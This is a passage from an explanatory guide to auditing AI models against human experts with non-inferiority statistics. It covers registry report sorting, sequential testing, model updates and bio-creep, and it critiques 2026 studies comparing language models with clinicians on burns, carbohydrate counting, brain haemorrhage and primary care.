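The auditors can check the registrars' accuracy by mixing in 100 reports whose correct answers are already known, for example from later hospital records. Registrars who are 98% accurate will make six or more errors less than 2% of the time, so six or more would be a reason to investigate. This check would detect a fall in accuracy to 90% about 94% of the time, but a fall to 96% only about 21% of the time. The auditors should leave these reports out of the main comparison because they are not a random sample.

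Adjudicators need their own test cases, which should be disagreements in which the correct side is already known. Their results on these cases also give an estimate of e in the formula above.

A deliberately weaker model can serve as a third arm, much like the placebo arm in a drug trial, which lets researchers check directly whether the established drug still beats placebo. Auditors can run an older or smaller model on the same documents and check whether the results show it to be worse than the experts. If the weaker model's true accuracy is 94% and the experts' is 98%, an audit of 1,506 reports will almost always find the model significantly worse. In about 80% of audits, the whole interval will lie below −2 points. The third arm adds about 117 disagreements to adjudicate, which takes two hours at a minute each.

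The weaker model should be only a little worse than the margin allows. The registry's failed first model is a poor choice because it was about 18 points behind, and even a badly run audit would detect such a gap. Reversing some of the current model's answers at random would also work poorly, because many of the errors would be on easy reports, where adjudicators would spot them at once.

Under the European draft, companies running trials without a placebo arm should compare the established drug's results, the patients, the protocol deviations and the missing data with those of earlier trials. Auditors can also compare the experts' accuracy, their reading time and the share of reports they label reportable with figures from ordinary work. If registrars who are normally 98% accurate score 94% in the audit, a narrow pass is weak evidence that the model matches their usual accuracy.

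### Which documents the audit covers

Gondara and colleagues drew their sample only from reports that eMaRC, the registry's rule-based program, had flagged. The comparison is fair, because the model and the registrars receive only flagged reports in practice. But the audit doesn't cover the roughly 443,000 reports that eMaRC rejects each year. If one in 200 of those were reportable, the registry would lose about 2,200 a year, more than the 1,780 that its registrars would miss at 98% accuracy.

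The registry believes that eMaRC misses very few reportable reports, and a separate sample could test that. If registrars read 1,500 rejected reports and found none that was reportable, the registry could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of rejected reports are reportable, or fewer than about 890 a year. Reading the sample would take 25 hours. Without it, the registry can claim that its model sorts flagged reports as well as its registrars do, but not that its whole system finds nearly every tumour.

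A computer should draw the sample before anyone sees the model's answers, and nobody should replace a document because it is long or badly scanned. The documents should also be newer than the model's training data.

### What blinding prevents

Blinding the experts to the model's answers keeps them from following it. A registrar who sees "reportable" may accept it without reading closely, and then the registrar and the model agree even where the model is wrong. The registry's blinding prevented this, but it could not prevent registrars from taking extra care because they knew they were in an audit. Mixing the audited reports into the normal queue would solve that problem.

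Blinding the adjudicators keeps them from favouring a colleague or a machine. They should see both answers in the same layout and in random order. Blinding is easy with labels such as "reportable", but in longer texts a chatbot's style may reveal which answer it wrote. Auditors can check by asking the adjudicators to guess which answer came from the model. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

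Neither kind of blinding corrects for an adjudicator who approves almost everything. Approving almost every answer from both sides hides the difference between them, so the audit still needs test cases with answers known to be wrong.

### Refusals, unreadable outputs and missing answers

Suppose a model refuses to answer, or returns text the software can't read, on 45 of 1,506 reports. It gets 98% of the others right, and the experts get 98% of all the reports right. If the auditors drop the 45 reports, the model and the experts tie. If they count them as errors, the model's accuracy is 95.1%, 2.9 points below the experts'. Dropping them is hard to defend, because models are more likely to fail on long or garbled reports. The European draft likewise says that researchers should generally avoid analyses that leave out patients with missing data or protocol deviations.

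The right rule for scoring an unreadable or missing answer depends on what happens in daily use. If the deployed system tries again after an unreadable output, the audit should allow the same number of attempts. If nobody would notice the failure, the audit should count it as an error. If a registrar takes over, the organisation can count the registrar's answer as the system's, but it must report how often this happens. Under that rule, a model could be 8 points behind the registrars on the reports it answers, decline nine reports in ten, and still pass at a 2-point margin about 99% of the time. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients on the weaker drug take more of an additional medicine, which makes up for the drug's weakness.

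Experts also leave some answers blank, for example when their minute runs out. Counting these blanks as errors favours the model. It is safer to let the experts finish, or to repeat the analysis with the missing answers counted as correct.

When results are missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as lost files, the FDA suggests filling them in as if the null hypothesis of inferiority were true. With 45 lost files and a 2-point margin, this lowers the model's score by about one document, which is too lenient for refusals. The European draft warns against filling in missing results for the model and the experts from the same distribution, because this makes their scores more similar.

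### What a monthly batch can show

Gondara and colleagues say that the registry's monthly batches of about 126 reports allow "early and frequent interventions". If the model and the registrars are both 98% accurate and make independent errors, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 3.5 points either way, so one batch can't show non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. Tango's test needs at least 189 reports to show it with that margin, even with no discordant reports.

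A batch can still reveal a large drop in accuracy, however. The registry's first model was right on roughly 80% of reports overall. With one month's reports, the interval for its accuracy minus that of registrars who were 98% accurate would have been about −25 to −11 points.

Combining the batches at the end of the year gives the planned precision, but only for the year's average. A model that matches the registrars for nine months and then falls 4 points behind for the last three is 1 point worse on average, and it would still pass about four times in ten. Auditors should therefore plot the monthly results as well as testing the combined results.

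### Early looks and false passes

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that testing the accumulated data every month and declaring success at the first pass raises the risk of a false positive. A model exactly at the margin passes a single test one time in forty, but over twelve monthly tests it passes at least once about one time in ten.

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald described a method for testing data as they arrive. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials, partly because a trial might never reach a stopping point. Drug trials now mostly use group-sequential designs, which fix a small number of looks at the data in advance and set a stricter threshold for each.

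*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two standard rules for equally spaced looks. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate:

threshold at look k = c × √(K / k)

K is the number of looks, and the constant c keeps the total error rate at the chosen level. For four looks and a 2.5% error rate, c is 2.02. The table shows what this would mean for the registry, assuming equal accuracy and independent errors.

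| Reports read | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Equal model clears Pocock | Equal model clears O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 2.36 | 4.05 | 34% | 2% |
| 753 | 2.36 | 2.86 | 66% | 46% |
| 1,130 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 85% | 85% |
| 1,506 | 2.36 | 2.02 | 94% | 97% |

At the final look, the O'Brien–Fleming critical value is only slightly above the 1.96 used in an ordinary test, so the method suits an audit that will probably run to the end. A 2026 protocol for a trial of antibiotics in heart surgery, *Multicentre, adaptive, double-blind, three-arm, placebo-controlled, non-inferiority trial examining antimicrobial prophylaxis duration*, schedules O'Brien–Fleming looks after 3,060 and 6,120 of its 9,180 patients.

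An organisation that has already deployed its model gains little if the model passes its audit early. *Major adverse limb events*, the protocol of a trial comparing two kinds of balloon for opening leg arteries, quotes an argument that running a non-inferiority trial to completion poses no real ethical problem. Interim analyses matter more for detecting harm. The trial plans one after half of its patients, using a 99.95% interval, and its planners think it is unlikely to show non-inferiority unless the new treatment is actually superior.

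The same reasoning suggests that the registry should declare success only at the end of the year and use the monthly batches to look for problems. Monthly tests at the 2.5% level would give a good model at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads someone to read the disputed reports.

The European draft warns that changing the sample size partway can substantially raise the rate of false passes, even if nobody looks at which side is ahead. It accepts only methods that reliably control this error. An auditor who plans to recalculate the discordant share after six months should first check the whole procedure by simulation.

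### Methods that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid methods let auditors look at the data as often as they like and stop at any time, without the fixed schedule that group-sequential designs require. One such method uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated as data arrive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that the stated coverage of a confidence sequence applies to all sample sizes at once, rather than to one size chosen beforehand as with an ordinary interval.

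Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. At 1,506 reports, the registry's ordinary 95% interval extends about 1.0 points either way, while a common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at that sample size, extends about 1.5 points. The sequence would need about 2.4 times as many reports to match the ordinary interval's width.

Another method uses e-values, which measure the evidence against a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so large values are rare. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, developed an e-value version of TOST. They also note that e-values from independent studies can be multiplied, which is convenient for monthly batches. For non-inferiority at the 2.5% level, the model passes when the running product reaches 1/0.025, or 40.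 Monthly values of 3, 0.8, 5 and 4 multiply to 48, so the model passes even though the 0.8 slightly lowered the product. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, gives the guarantee behind this threshold, which is that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Similar methods can control false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monthly check on deployed credit-risk models. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, provided the check's model of the data holds. For an audit that will run for years, this figure is more useful than the error rate of a single test.

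### The comparison with Bayesian trials

Gondara and colleagues write that their monthly scheme mirrors Bayesian trial designs, in which patients join continuously and researchers analyse the data repeatedly. But ordinary group-sequential trials also do both. A Bayesian trial also needs a prior, which describes how likely each possible difference seemed before the data, and a rule for acting on the updated probabilities. Their paper describes neither, and its sample size comes from a conventional formula.

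Repeated looks at the data can raise the rate of false passes in a Bayesian analysis too. Suppose the registry began with a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally likely, and passed the model once the probability of a loss under 2 points exceeded 97.5%. At any single look, this rule is nearly the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. With monthly looks over a year, it would pass a model whose true loss is exactly 2 points about one time in ten. Planners can fix this by simulating the whole year and raising the threshold until false passes are rare enough.

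A real Bayesian design could still help the registry, because the prior could include last year's audit. But the model's past performance would then count toward this year's result, which is risky if the model or the reports have changed. The FDA wrote in 2016 that it had little experience with Bayesian non-inferiority trials for new drugs.

### When the model changes during the year

Suppose a model is 1 point better than the experts until June, when the developer replaces it with a version that is 3 points worse than the experts. The pooled result for the year is 1 point worse, which describes neither version. The old version's reports are weak evidence about the new one, and including them could help it pass. An audit should record the exact version behind every answer and treat a new version as a new system until there is evidence to the contrary.

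The easiest check is to run both versions on the stored documents. Their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of documents on which their answers differ. If the update changes three of 1,506 answers, accuracy on the stored documents has changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and pooling the two versions' results would do little harm. If it changes 60, accuracy could have shifted by up to 4 points, and adjudicators have to check whether it did.

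Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls before switching to a new version of an AI judge, to check whether the scores have bunched together, the ranking has changed, or all the scores have moved up or down together. Recalibration can fix only the last of these problems. A test of this size can detect a collapse like Mistral's, but 200 reports are far too few to rule out a 2-point loss in accuracy.

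Reusing stored documents saves expert time because the experts have already read them. If there are only two labels, an earlier ruling on a document also shows whether the new version is right. But a developer who has seen the documents can tune the new version to them, so the final test needs new documents. Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. If a developer submits ten independent candidates for separate audits, and each is exactly at the margin, at least one passes about 22% of the time.

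### Bio-creep

Even if every audit is sound, small losses can add up over a series of updates, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Suppose each new version is 1 point less accurate than the last, and the auditors compare it only with the last version, using a 2-point margin. If the two versions disagree on 2% of reports, the new version passes an audit of 1,506 reports about 79% of the time. If five such updates pass in a row, the model is 5 points less accurate than the original.

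Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the approval of updates to medical software. They measured sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and specificity (the share of other cases correctly cleared), with a 5-point margin for each. An update had to be non-inferior on both measures and better on at least one.

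In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Two successive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity and specificity of the model in use at the end.

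| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% and 78.7% | 69.7% and 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% and 71.9% | 80.1% and 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% and 77.8% | 74.9% and 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% and 78.1% | 79.9% and 79.9% |

In the simulation of gradual decline, comparing only with the last version lost about 7 points. Comparing only with the first version prevented that loss, but in the other simulation it kept only about half as much improvement as the other two policies. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations. This policy tests a candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so the separate comparisons need no correction for multiple testing. It also limits the expected number of bad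 approvals to 0.2 within a window of 15 time points.

This protection slows down good updates. When every proposed model was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with this policy and 77.1% when each proposed model was compared only with the last version. The policy also failed when the models' relative performance kept changing. In that simulation it ended at 63% on both measures, while the first model would have scored 77%. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

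### The last version or the experts

Testing every version against the experts stops losses from accumulating without limit, because each version has to be within 2 points of the same people. But, like comparing with the first version, it can pass a model that is more than 2 points worse than the one it replaces. If a model reaches 99.5% accuracy and its successor drops to 97%, the successor is still within 2 points of experts who are right 98% of the time. On reportable reports alone, that drop would mean about 2,200 more misses a year.

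The experts may also change. Once a model does the routine sorting, registrars get less practice at it, and new staff may never have done it full-time. If their accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, a model that was right 95% of the time would be only 1 point behind instead of 3. Such a drop would violate the constancy assumption, and the auditors can check for it by giving current registrars some old reports with settled answers.

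An organisation should therefore use both comparisons. The new version should be non-inferior to the experts on fresh documents, within the margin the organisation chose for patient or registry harm, and non-inferior to the best version approved so far, within a smaller margin. The second comparison needs little expert time, because adjudicators read only the documents the two versions disagree on. If the versions disagree on 1% of documents and are equally accurate, showing with 90% power that any loss of accuracy is below 1 percentage point takes about 1,050 documents, of which only ten or eleven need adjudication.

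## What published comparisons of language models with clinicians have shown

Four studies from 2026 each set a margin and compared an AI system with clinicians, on burns, carbohydrate counting, a complication of brain haemorrhage, and primary care for older people. Each reported at least one success, but only the burn result would clearly hold if the margin were halved. But the burn margin was so wide that a program answering "zero" for every burn would probably have passed.

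### Burn size and burn depth

Emergency physicians estimate what share of the body's surface a burn covers to help them decide how much fluid to give and whether to refer the patient to a burn centre. *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment* (Aykut, Karayıl and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5 model with 18 emergency physicians in Van, Türkiye, using photographs of 64 burned regions from 52 patients. The reference standard was the consensus of a burn surgeon and two other emergency physicians who judged the same photographs.

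The comparator was the median of the 18 physicians' estimates, which is harder to match than one physician's estimate because individual over- and underestimates partly cancel. The physicians' median was off by 0.89 percentage points on average and the model by 1.40. The typical gap between the two errors was 0.25 points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.50. That limit was below the 3-point margin, so the model was non-inferior.

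That typical gap is a kind of median, so a few large errors barely change it. The difference between the average errors was 0.51 points, slightly above the upper limit for the typical gap.

Aykut and colleagues chose a margin of 3 points because differences of that size are unlikely to change the first decisions in an emergency department. But those decisions depend on the burned area of the whole body, and the margin applied to single regions. Judging by the study's regression figures, the average region covered only about 3.1% of the body. A program that always answered "0%" would therefore have been off by about 3.1 points on average, or 2.2 points more than the physicians. Allowing for chance, the upper limit of that difference would be about 2.8 points, still inside the margin. The model's result was much better and would have passed with a margin of 0.5 points.

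Burn depth was a secondary outcome with no non-inferiority margin, so a hospital that read only "non-inferior for burn assessment" would miss that the model did badly on it. The model called 59 of the 64 regions superficial, including the only full-thickness burn and 13 of the 16 other regions that the panel judged deeper than superficial. It agreed with the panel on 48 regions, one more than it would have by calling every burn superficial. Its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the physicians.

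### Carbohydrates in a meal

People with type 1 diabetes estimate the carbohydrate in a meal to work out their insulin dose. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) tested the four chatbots on descriptions of 124 invented meals, with exact ingredients and weights. Two diabetes specialists and a nutritionist worked together to calculate the correct carbohydrate amounts from food tables.

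The clinicians' figures were both the comparator and the reference standard, so the study can show how closely a chatbot reproduces a careful calculation, but not whether it is as accurate as a clinician working alone. Some of the apparent errors may have been the clinicians' own. The team annotated 30 ChatGPT errors and attributed ten to discrepancies in the reference figures.

The margin was ±5% of the clinicians' average of 33.71 grams, or about ±1.7 grams. The intervals below come from the published averages and standard deviations. The limits of agreement are the range expected to contain about 95% of individual errors. Large meals have more than 50 grams of carbohydrate.

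| Chatbot | Average error (g) | 90% interval for the average (g) | Limits of agreement (g) | Large meals off by more than 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 | −7.8 to +7.2 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 | −3.3 to −0.3 | −21.9 to +18.2 | 7 of 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.1 | −2.7 to +0.5 | −22.1 to +19.9 | 7 of 24 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −2.6 | −4.3 to −0.8 | −25.2 to +20.1 | 11 of 24 |

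Only ChatGPT passed TOST with a ±5% margin. The team then tried ±10%, about 3.4 grams, to see whether a wider margin would let the others pass. Gemini and DeepSeek did, but Gemini passed by less than a tenth of a gram and would have failed at the 2.5% significance level.

The ordinary tests found no significant difference for any of the four, including Claude (p = 0.54). Those tests use ranks, so a minority of very large underestimates has little influence on them. However, a simple 95% interval for Claude's average error, −4.6 to −0.5 grams, excludes zero.

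The sample was also too small for three of the chatbots. By the usual formula, 124 meals give 80% power with a ±5% equivalence margin only if the standard deviation of the errors is about 6.4 grams or less. ChatGPT's was 3.8 grams, and the others' were above 10. Even with an average error of zero, a chatbot as variable as Gemini would pass the test only about 15% of the time, and one as variable as Claude would almost never pass.

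### Equal averages can hide large errors

TOST on the average error lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If a chatbot overestimates carbohydrates by 20 grams at lunch and underestimates them by 20 grams at dinner, its average error is zero. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams, each mistake changes the dose by two units. The lunchtime dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the dinner dose would leave it too high.

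Gemini and DeepSeek met the ±10% margin even though their individual errors ranged about 20 grams in either direction. A larger study would not reveal this problem, because adding meals narrows the confidence interval for the average, which makes the test easier to pass, without reducing the individual errors.

Drug statisticians distinguish average bioequivalence, which compares means, from individual bioequivalence, which concerns whether a particular patient could safely switch products. Audit planners can make a similar distinction by also limiting individual errors. They choose the size of error that could do harm and the minimum share of cases that must stay below it, then require the whole confidence interval for that share to lie above the minimum.

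Zagaroli and colleagues note that errors above about 10 grams have been associated with worse blood sugar control in some settings. If at least 90% of meals had to be within 10 grams, ChatGPT would pass, because it was within 10 grams on 122 of the 124 meals and the lower end of its 95% interval is 94%. The other three models would fail, because they were within 10 grams on 89% to 91% of meals, with the lower ends of their intervals between 82% and 85%. These three include the two models that met the ±10% margin on the average.

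The limit should also hold for the cases where errors are most likely. ChatGPT was within 10 grams on 23 of the 24 large meals, but the lower end of the confidence interval for that proportion is 79%. To show that ChatGPT is within 10 grams on at least 90% of large meals, the study would have needed 36 such meals with no errors above 10 grams, and more if there were any.

When clinicians' errors are also measured, the limit can be a non-inferiority margin on the rate of large errors. In the burn study, the model was off by more than 3 points on eight regions, and the physicians' median was off by that much on two. The model's rate of large errors was 9 percentage points higher, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 17 to 19 points, depending on how many regions had large errors from both. To show non-inferiority, the margin would have to be larger than that upper end, which few hospitals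 would accept.

A score that combines different qualities can also hide individual failures. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, compared 292 pairs of summaries. The total scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), because the model's summaries were less complete but more concise. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's.

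### A complication of brain haemorrhage

After bleeding from a burst artery in the brain, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply days later. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 Thinking could predict this complication as well as two experienced intensive care specialists, using the records of 201 patients. A separate panel of three, blinded to the predictions, determined that 60 of the patients had developed it. This is the best reference standard of the four studies, because the predictions were checked against a later event and the panel took no part in the comparison.

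The model and the two specialists made predictions in three phases, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.703, 0.709 and 0.747, and the specialists scored between 0.712 and 0.764. With a margin of 0.10, the model was non-inferior to both specialists in every phase.

However, the model gave a percentage from 0 to 100, while the specialists chose one of four ranges, such as 26–50%. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the complication and one without. If a specialist puts both in the same range, the pair counts as a tie, worth half a point. A model that gives them 30% and 45% can earn the full point. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the same four ranges, its AUC in the first phase fell from 0.703 to 0.666. The intervals for its difference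 from the specialists then reached −0.109 and −0.105, past the margin. The model still passed in the second and third phases, but only narrowly in the second, where both intervals reached −0.098.

The fairer version depends on how the hospital would use the prediction. The finer scale is a real advantage if doctors would act on the exact percentage, but the four-range comparison is more relevant if they would act on a category such as "high risk". The study could have avoided the problem by asking the specialists for percentages too.

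The margin of 0.10 was wide for such a difficult task. A specialist with an AUC of 0.712 is 0.212 better than guessing, so the margin lets a model lose almost half of that advantage. Three standard severity scores, which doctors can calculate at admission, had AUCs of 0.671, 0.683 and 0.716. A model exactly at the margin would have an AUC between 0.612 and 0.664, below all three. The justification for 0.10 rested partly on an earlier stroke study that had used the same figure, but that does not show that the loss is acceptable here.

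The AUC also does not show what threshold the model and each specialist used to separate low from higher risk. Depending on the phase, the model rated two to seven of the 60 patients who developed the complication "low", compared with seven to nine for one specialist and 10 to 14 for the other. But the model was also more cautious with patients who stayed free of the complication, rating them "low" only 30.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for the specialists, so it would send many more of these patients for extra monitoring.

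### Diagnoses and orders in primary care

Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, tested a system that suggests diagnoses and orders (tests, scans and referrals) for patients aged 65 and over. The system is a neural network that processes medical notes with a BERT-type model and selects from fixed lists. The team trained it on records from one US health system to imitate the clinicians there.

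Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 encounters, and a data error removed one of the 800 reviews. For each encounter, the reviewer saw a list from the main model, from a second version tuned on respected diagnosticians, or from the clinician who had seen the patient, without knowing which. Reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and added any that were missing, and the number of disagreements was the total of both. The margin was one disagreement per encounter.

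For diagnoses, the main model's lists drew 0.31 more disagreements per encounter than the real clinicians' lists, with a 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.53. The paper subtracts in the other direction, so its figures are negative. The model was equivalent to the clinicians within the margin but also significantly worse, like the model with 26 and 10 discordant documents in the earlier table of invented audits. For orders, the model drew 1.3 more disagreements, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.6, so it failed the test. The second version had almost the same results.

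A margin of one disagreement per encounter is generous. The real clinicians' diagnoses drew a median of one, so a model could draw about twice as many and still pass. With a margin of half a disagreement, neither version would have passed even on diagnoses.

The task was also easier than diagnosing a new illness, because many of the diagnoses were long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which the model could often find in the patient's record. Without the earlier diagnoses, its average AUC across conditions fell from 0.896 to 0.651. The study therefore gives little evidence that the model can recognise a new illness. Because both the model and the reviewers reflect ordinary practice, the reviewers might also not notice if the list omitted a condition that clinicians commonly overlook.

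### The four studies side by side

| | Aykut and colleagues | Zagaroli and colleagues | Ay and colleagues | Streiffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Burn size | Carbohydrate counting | Predicting delayed cerebral ischaemia | Diagnoses and orders |
| Sample | 64 regions, 52 patients | 124 invented meals | 201 patients, 60 with the complication | 799 encounters |
| Comparator | Median of 18 physicians | Joint calculation by three clinicians | Two specialists | Decisions recorded in real care |
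| Truth | Panel of three, same photographs | The comparator's own figures | Later outcome, blinded panel | Opinions of ten blinded reviewers |
| Margin | 3 points | ±5% of the average | 0.10 AUC | One disagreement per encounter |
| Level per test | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Result | Non-inferior | One of four chatbots equivalent | Non-inferior, but not in phase 1 on equal scales | Diagnoses equivalent, orders not |
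| With half the margin | Passes | ChatGPT just fails | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Main weakness | Margin as large as the average burn | No separate human comparator | Margin admits models worse than simple scores | Margin as large as the usual number of disagreements |

The half-margin row for the haemorrhage study uses a further analysis that excluded patients whose complication had begun before the data were complete. The lower ends of the intervals for the second and third phases were −0.066, −0.066, −0.065 and −0.049, so only one of the four comparisons would pass with a margin of 0.05.

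### Trials in live care

None of these four systems affected a patient's treatment during its study. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of those, 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Basu (2026), in a commentary on one such trial, also writes that evidence from live care is scarce and that the existing trials are narrow.

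Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, ran a randomised non-inferiority trial with patients. Two groups of 88 adults in Sweden took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy and received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. A language model wrote the feedback for one group, and a human therapist wrote it for the other. Half of each group were told the wrong source, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of patients' expectations. Another 44 adults took the course without feedback, and 43 went on a waiting list.

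The non-inferiority margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on a 68-point social anxiety scale. After treatment, the groups differed by about 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.62 to +5.91. The interval extends beyond 3.32 points in both directions, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. It also includes zero, so the trial did not show that either kind of feedback was better.

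The team planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263. Hlynsson and colleagues estimate the power at 50–60%, but the actual interval implies about 28% if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. At that precision, 90% power would require roughly 990 people in the feedback groups instead of 176.

The abstract's conclusion is nevertheless that the barrier to AI support may lie in patients' expectations rather than in outcomes. That is reassurance based on an inconclusive result, as in the aortic dissection study.

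The comparison was also narrower than one between AI and therapists in general. Ten of the 13 therapists were psychology students in their last term of clinical training. A licensed psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent, although none needed changing. The team also switched to a newer model partway through the study.

The trial's extra groups provide a check on assay sensitivity that most audits lack. Patients on the course improved far more than those on the waiting list, which shows that the trial could detect a large effect. For feedback, though, the equivalent of a placebo is the course without feedback. If human feedback adds little to the course, AI feedback that also adds little will look just as good.

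Another randomised trial, this one of training rather than patient care, had the same problem with precision. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* compared learners who practised on AI-written cases with learners who practised on real ones. The AI group scored 0.335 points lower on a ten-point test (interval −1.006 to +0.337), and the margin was 0.5 points. The interval extends 0.67 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin, so the trial would have failed even if the two groups had scored the same.

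*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the largest of these live trials, which did not test non-inferiority. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI help and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI group, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

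If the protocol had set a margin of 1.25, the adjusted result would have met it, since the upper end of its interval is 1.08. The unadjusted result would have failed, because the raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08 with a simple interval from 0.81 to 1.43, which ignores the grouping of patients by clinician. The adjusted result therefore doesn't prove that AI help does no harm, and the protocol of a non-inferiority trial has to specify the adjustment as well as the margin. This trial also compared clinicians with AI help to clinicians without it, so it cannot show that a model could replace them.

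### How to read such a paper

All four teams say that they chose their main margin in advance, but Streiffer and colleagues state that they neither registered nor published a protocol. The therapy trial received ethical approval in March 2025 but was not entered in a public registry until April 2026. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers about when the margins were set, though this doesn't mean that anyone changed one. The ±10% margin in the carbohydrate study was clearly meant to test whether more chatbots would pass, so the additional passes at that margin are weaker evidence than ChatGPT's pass at ±5%.

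A sample size calculation requires a margin, so reporting one suggests that the margin was chosen before the data were collected. The carbohydrate and primary care studies report a calculation, and the burn and haemorrhage studies do not. A missing calculation doesn't invalidate a passed test, but it matters if the researchers could have stopped collecting data when the result looked good. That is less likely in the burn study, which had a fixed recruitment period, and in the haemorrhage study, which took every eligible patient over six years. In the information extraction study, the sample size determined the margins.

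Readers who doubt a margin can compare the end of the confidence interval with a margin of their own. It also helps to work out how a useless system, such as the program that answers "0%" for every burn, would score. If that system would pass, the margin is too wide, however the paper justifies it.

The reporting rules in the CONSORT extension for randomised non-inferiority and equivalence trials, last updated in 2012, make these checks easier. Under these rules, a trial report should explain why the design was chosen, state and justify the margin, and show how the sample size follows from it. The report should also state whether the interval is one- or two-sided, and preferably plot it against the margin. To support the constancy assumption, it should compare the trial's patients and treatments with those in the trials that established the old treatment. Most comparisons of models with clinicians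 are not randomised trials, but they could report the same information.

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for studies of language models in health care, covers details that a drug trial does not have. Ay and colleagues followed it, and they list the model version, prompt, input data, output format and use of separate sessions among the details that such studies need to report. They fixed their prompt after a pilot and opened a new chat for each prediction. But the website showed only the label "GPT-5.5 Thinking", with no stable version number, so nobody can later confirm that they are testing the same model. The burn study's model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", has a similar weakness, because a provider can change which model that name refers to.
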